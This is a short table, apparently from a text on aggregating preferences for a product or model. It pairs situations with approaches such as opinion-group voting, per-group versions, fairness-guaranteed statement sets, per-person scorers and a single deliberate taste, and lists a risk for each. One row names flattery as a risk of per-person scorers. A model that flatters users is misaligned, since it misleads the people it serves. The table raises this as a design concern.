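| The product needs a long list of rules | Votes counted by opinion group, then a test of the whole product | The rules may conflict |
| Buyers fall into a few large groups | One version for each group | Each version has to pay for itself |
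| A report has to show the range of opinion | A small set of statements with a fairness guarantee | The model may misjudge what people think |
| People use the product alone and often | A scorer for each person, for matters of taste only | Flattery, and too little data at first |
| People can easily choose something else | One deliberate taste | Many people may dislike it |
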